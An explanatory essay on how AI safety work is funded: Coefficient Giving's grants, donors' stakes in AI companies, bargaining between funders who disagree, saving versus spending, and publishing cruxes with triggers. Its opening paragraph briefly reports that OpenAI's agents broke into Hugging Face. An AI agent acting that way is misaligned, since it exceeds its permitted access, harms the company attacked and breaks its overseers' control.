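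The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving's AI teams expected to direct about $1 billion from Good Ventures in 2026 (lukeprog, 2026, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*). Good Ventures also supports Redwood Research, which OpenAI brought in to investigate after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face (Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*).

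| From | To | Amount | Work it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Resolution | $160 million, of which $108 million is unconditional | Alignment theory |
| Coefficient Giving | Redwood Research | $36 million | AI safety research |
| Moskovitz | MIRI | $10 million | Policy and public campaigning |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | MIRI | $1.6 million, matching other donations | Policy and public campaigning |
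| The small grantmaker who avoids interpretability | Individuals and very small organisations | Mostly under $50,000 each | Projects for surviving superintelligence |

The same fortune therefore probably funds both Resolution, which hopes that theory can still help, and MIRI, which no longer expects its own research to solve the problem. This needn't be inconsistent, since a donor can be unsure which is right. Resolution's $160 million grant is 16 times the size of Moskovitz's gift to MIRI, but MIRI's budget is so small that it couldn't have spent that much quickly.

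Money isn't the only limit. Peter Favaloro, who made technical grants at Open Philanthropy, said by early 2025 that it had too few grantmakers, and that it had also found surprisingly few excellent projects ready for funding. According to lukeprog, a new grantmaker would probably direct over $30 million in the first year, and if Coefficient Giving hired one fewer, that money would usually sit in an account for another year. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* warns that much of the new funding may take years to spend. (Coefficient Giving is also the main funder of 80,000 Hours.)

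Scott Alexander found this hard to believe. In a comment on lukeprog's post, he named five organisations that could each use another $10 million. He added that the Survival and Flourishing Fund hires people for a month or two, sometimes including him, to give away millions using common sense. He argued that Coefficient Giving could do the same if this works, and that the fund should stop if it does harm.

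The reply was that some groups want a wider range of donors, some could spend more but not well enough to meet Coefficient Giving's standard, and others are waiting for someone to assess them. The new staff would spend most of their time developing strategy and creating organisations, which takes longer than answering applications. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* is a call for founders to create organisations that work on "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns".

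When good applicants are scarce, it is reasonable for grantmakers to choose a problem and recruit someone to solve it, but this makes their own beliefs more important. They will mostly get organisations that share their assumptions, whereas choosing among applicants lets them fund ideas they would never have had. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's temporary grantmakers may make cruder choices, but if they hold different views, they are less likely to all make the same mistake.

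### Donors with a stake in AI companies

Much of the expected money depends on the companies that pessimists fear. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, predicts that AI wealth will add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends. Stan points out that the money depends on Anthropic and OpenAI selling shares to the public, and that independent scrutiny of AI is coming to depend on the companies' valuations. Only part of the $40 billion would go to AI safety. An organisation shouldn't hire staff in expectation of this money until the shares have been sold and a donor has signed an agreement.

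An anonymous commenter on *How the AI safety community can counter safety washing* makes a more serious charge, that many influential people in effective altruism have close ties to AI companies and "complete financial exposure" to them. The comment is weak evidence, but some of these investments are public. Jaan Tallinn, the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz took part. This doesn't show what either man owns now or that his investments have influenced a grant. Both have also helped to pay for MIRI's campaign for a halt, which is some evidence against a financial motive, since a halt would probably reduce the value of AI investments.

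The OpenAI Foundation has the most obvious conflict of interest, because nearly all its wealth is its stake in OpenAI. *AI 161 Part 2 Every Debate on AI* complains that the foundation is worth over $100 billion but promised to spend less than 1 per cent of that in 2026, mostly on causes unrelated to superintelligence. If the foundation funded a successful campaign to halt AI development and OpenAI lost half its value, the foundation would lose more than $50 billion.

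A safety fund may also have reason to hold AI shares, because they would be worth most if AI advances quickly, which is when money for safety may be most useful. Suppose a $100 million fund could hold either cash or AI shares, and the shares would be worth $150 million if progress is fast and $50 million if it is slow. Suppose also that the two outcomes are equally likely and that each dollar does twice as much good if progress is fast, so it counts as two. The cash is then worth $150 million on average and the shares $175 million.

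But this reasoning assumes that money is less useful when progress is slow. If governments deliberately slowed AI down, as many pessimists hope they will, the fund might want to pay for years of alignment research just after its shares had fallen. It would also have a financial reason to oppose the slowdown. A foundation that keeps such shares should disclose this and let people who own none decide on grants for slowdown campaigns.

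### Two funders who disagree

Suppose Funder A and Funder B each have $10 million. A likes a research project and thinks a slowdown campaign would do harm. B thinks the reverse. Both see some value in tools for verifying compliance with an AI agreement.

| Value of one unit of money | To Funder A | To Funder B |
|---|---|---|
| Research project | +3 | −2 |
| Slowdown campaign | −1 | +4 |
| Verification | +1.5 | +1.5 |

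If funders A and B each fund their favourite option, A gains 3 from its own grant and loses 1 because of B's, while B gains 4 and loses 2, so each ends up with 2. If both fund verification, each gets 3. They don't have to settle their disagreement first, because both prefer two verification grants to one research grant and one campaign.

Each would do even better by breaking the agreement. If B funds verification and A secretly funds the research, A gets 4.5 and B gets −0.5. If A funds verification and B secretly campaigns, B gets 5.5 and A gets 0.5. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so A and B need a way to enforce the agreement. For example, they could pay into a joint account that releases the money only when both have paid.

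Even if both can be trusted, the reasoning can fail in several ways:

- **The disagreement is too mild.** If A thought the campaign was merely useless, A would get 3 when each funded its favourite, and would gain nothing from the deal.
- **Somebody else pays for the research.** If another donor takes over when A withdraws, B gets 3 from verification but still loses 2 because of the research. That leaves B with 1, less than without the deal.
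- **Verification can't use the money.** There may not be enough engineers to hire. If the second unit is worth less than 0.5, the two funders do better with their favourites.

A billion-dollar foundation could make such a deal with a much smaller funder, as long as each moves the same amount into verification. Suppose A had ten units and B had one. A would refuse to move all its money into verification, since it would get 16.5 instead of 29. But it would gain by moving one unit if B moved its one unit too. A would lose 1.5 by giving up a unit of research and gain 2.5 because B had replaced a campaign with verification, for a net gain of 1.

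Deals like this also reward exaggeration, because a funder that pretends to hate another's project may get paid for accepting it. Both funders should therefore write down their values before they bargain.

### Spreading bets, concentrating or saving

Funding a little of everything protects a foundation when its projects might fail for different reasons, but it wastes money when one project undoes another. Suppose a foundation can't tell whether A or B is right and has three units to spend. If it gives one each to research, the campaign and verification, the total is 3.5 by either funder's values. Putting all three into verification would raise that total to 4.5, if verification could use the money.

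Putting everything into the campaign also gives 4.5 on average if A and B are equally likely to be right, but the result is 12 if B is right and −3 if A is. This makes sense if the foundation has good reason to favour B, or if its money is a small part of the total. A donor with $50,000 can give it all to the best neglected project because larger funders already back other things. But when a foundation supplies a large share of the field's money, other funders give too little to offset its mistakes.

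*Our grantmaking process*, in which a fund explains how it chooses grants, recommends "hits-based giving". This means accepting many failures, as a venture capital firm does, because a few projects may succeed enormously. For example, if ten projects each have a 10 per cent chance of raising the probability of survival by one percentage point, their combined expected benefit is one point, although there is a 35 per cent chance that all ten fail. But an investor can lose only the money invested, whereas a safety project can make things worse. If each project also has a 5 per cent chance of lowering the probability of survival by two points, the expected benefit of all ten is zero.

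A funder that saves its money avoids backing the wrong side now, but the money is useless if dangerous AI arrives before the funder spends it. If there is a 15 per cent chance of that each year, money saved for two years has a 72 per cent chance of being useful, so each dollar would have to do 38 per cent more good than it would now to justify waiting. If the investment earned 10 per cent a year, the improvement needed would fall to about 14 per cent. A foundation might gain that much if it expected to learn, within those two years, which of two opposed projects was harmful.

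Saving also looks worse if new donors are about to arrive. Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance that Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares and the new money funds the best projects. In that case, a dollar saved does half as much good as a dollar spent today. Suppose also that if the listings fail, safety groups lose other income and a saved dollar does 1.5 times as much good. The average is 0.8 times as much, so the foundation should spend most of its money now. It may still want to keep a small reserve for an incident, when governments could want detailed proposals within weeks, but it should choose the recipients beforehand.

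### Cruxes, dates and triggers

Any of these choices may prove wrong, so a foundation needs a way to notice its mistakes. Ngo proposes that people making complicated decisions publish their cruxes, and later either admit that events have disproved them or explain why their cruxes have changed. He thinks individuals should do this in their own names, because no one person is accountable for a group statement. Each board member could write a page setting out their cruxes before the vote.

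Ngo says Dario Amodei once intended that Anthropic wouldn't advance capabilities. If Amodei had discussed that intention publicly, he argues, employees and outsiders could have responded when Anthropic began to advance frontier capabilities. Shortly before Jacob Coxon left with his warning about the race, Ngo wrote that no employee had publicly resigned over the change.

A crux is more useful with a date and a trigger, meaning an event that everyone agrees in advance will change the plan. Here is how a foundation with a mixed set of grants might write them down at the end of 2026:

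| Crux | Review | Trigger | Change of plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory can produce something usable in time | End of 2027 | The team has no working example on a simple trained model | Don't renew; offer the staff six months' pay |
| Governments may accept binding limits | End of 2028 | No major government has introduced a bill | Move half the campaign money to verification |
| Dangerous AI is at least five years away | Every six months | An AI system completes a month-long research project without help | Start nothing that needs more than two years |
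| Evaluations change what companies do | Every year | No company has delayed or altered a model because of the results | Fund only tests whose results go to a regulator |

The 2024 plan shows why dates matter. It relied on companies making strict promises to stop, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind published looser policies within months of Anthropic's first one in September 2023. A supporter who had listed "other companies will match Anthropic's conditions" as a crux would have had to reconsider by the middle of 2024, almost two years before the series explained what had gone wrong.

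Paying in stages makes it easier to act on a trigger. Suppose a $10 million project has a 40 per cent chance of adding one point of survival. If the foundation pays everything at once, it buys 0.4 points in expectation. If it pays half at first and can reliably tell after a year whether the project will fail, it saves $3 million on average. If the uncertainty puts off good recruits and makes the project 10 per cent less valuable, the project would add 0.36 points, but the $3 million could buy another 0.12 at the same price per point, for a total of 0.48. Paying in stages is better here unless it makes the project more than 30 per cent less valuable.

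Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution lies between these extremes because about two thirds of it is unconditional. That gives the researchers security but leaves the funder less room to change its mind.

### If many people copied the choice

Ngo distrusts arguments that a project is helpful "on the margin", as one small addition to what everyone else is doing. In *What just happened?* he compares them to the reasoning of an investor who believes the market is a bubble but plans to sell just before it bursts. Such a plan depends on what many other people do, and they may be reasoning the same way.

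He therefore suggests that people choose as if they were also choosing for many others, since others may copy them or independently reach the same decision for similar reasons. He also thinks underestimating your influence is worse than overestimating it, because when you underestimate it, your actions matter more than you thought.

A grant that does good on its own can do harm when other foundations make similar grants. Suppose a grant raises the chance of survival by 0.05 points but also brings dangerous AI three days (0.1 months) closer, which lowers that chance by 0.02 points on Anna's figures. The net gain is 0.03 points. If ten foundations make similar grants, they compete for the same few good researchers, so the grants add only 0.15 points in total. But together they bring AI a month closer, which subtracts 0.2 points and leaves a net loss of 0.05 points.

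The test can also reject good projects if a board applies it too literally. For example, the world doesn't need ten copies of ARC, but that isn't a reason to close the one that exists. A board should instead ask what would happen if everyone followed its rule for choosing projects, such as "fund the best project that nobody else will pay for". Ngo admits that his principle is blunt, but he would rather people applied it too often than too rarely, even if they miss some good opportunities.

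### The cost of high standards

Ngo also expects people with integrity to turn down money, prestige or power at times, and this has provoked the strongest objections. Jan Kulveit, whose research group struggled after it kept dangerous ideas to itself, argued in reply to *What just happened?* that attention works like a currency. Ngo praises Daniel Kokotajlo for how he left OpenAI and warned the public, but people listened to Kokotajlo partly because he had worked there. With even better foresight, he would never have joined, and hardly anyone would have heard of him. Kulveit added that the same is partly true of Ngo, who used to work at DeepMind and OpenAI.

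Ngo answered that he wasn't trying to change most people. He thought that if a few leaders behaved very well, others would find it easier to follow their example. Another reader thought this missed the point, since the leaders Ngo praised had gained their influence by making the mistake he warned against.

Whether influence is worth the compromise depends on what people do once they have it. Suppose a researcher would have 1 unit of influence outside a frontier company and 10 units inside, but only a 20 per cent chance of still wanting to use it as planned after joining. If the researcher did nothing in the other 80 per cent of cases, the expected influence for good would be 2 units, twice as much as outside. But if the researcher used half of the influence in those cases to speed AI up, the expected result would be −2. The second case is quite likely if Kulveit is right about how money and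 status change people's beliefs.

He would rather change the rewards than ask people to keep making personal sacrifices. Foundations are well placed to do this. They can offer researchers who turn down a job at a frontier company a salary for five years instead of one, and publicise their work. The salary won't match the company's pay, but researchers will give up less by saying no, and people who never joined a frontier company will have a better chance of being heard.
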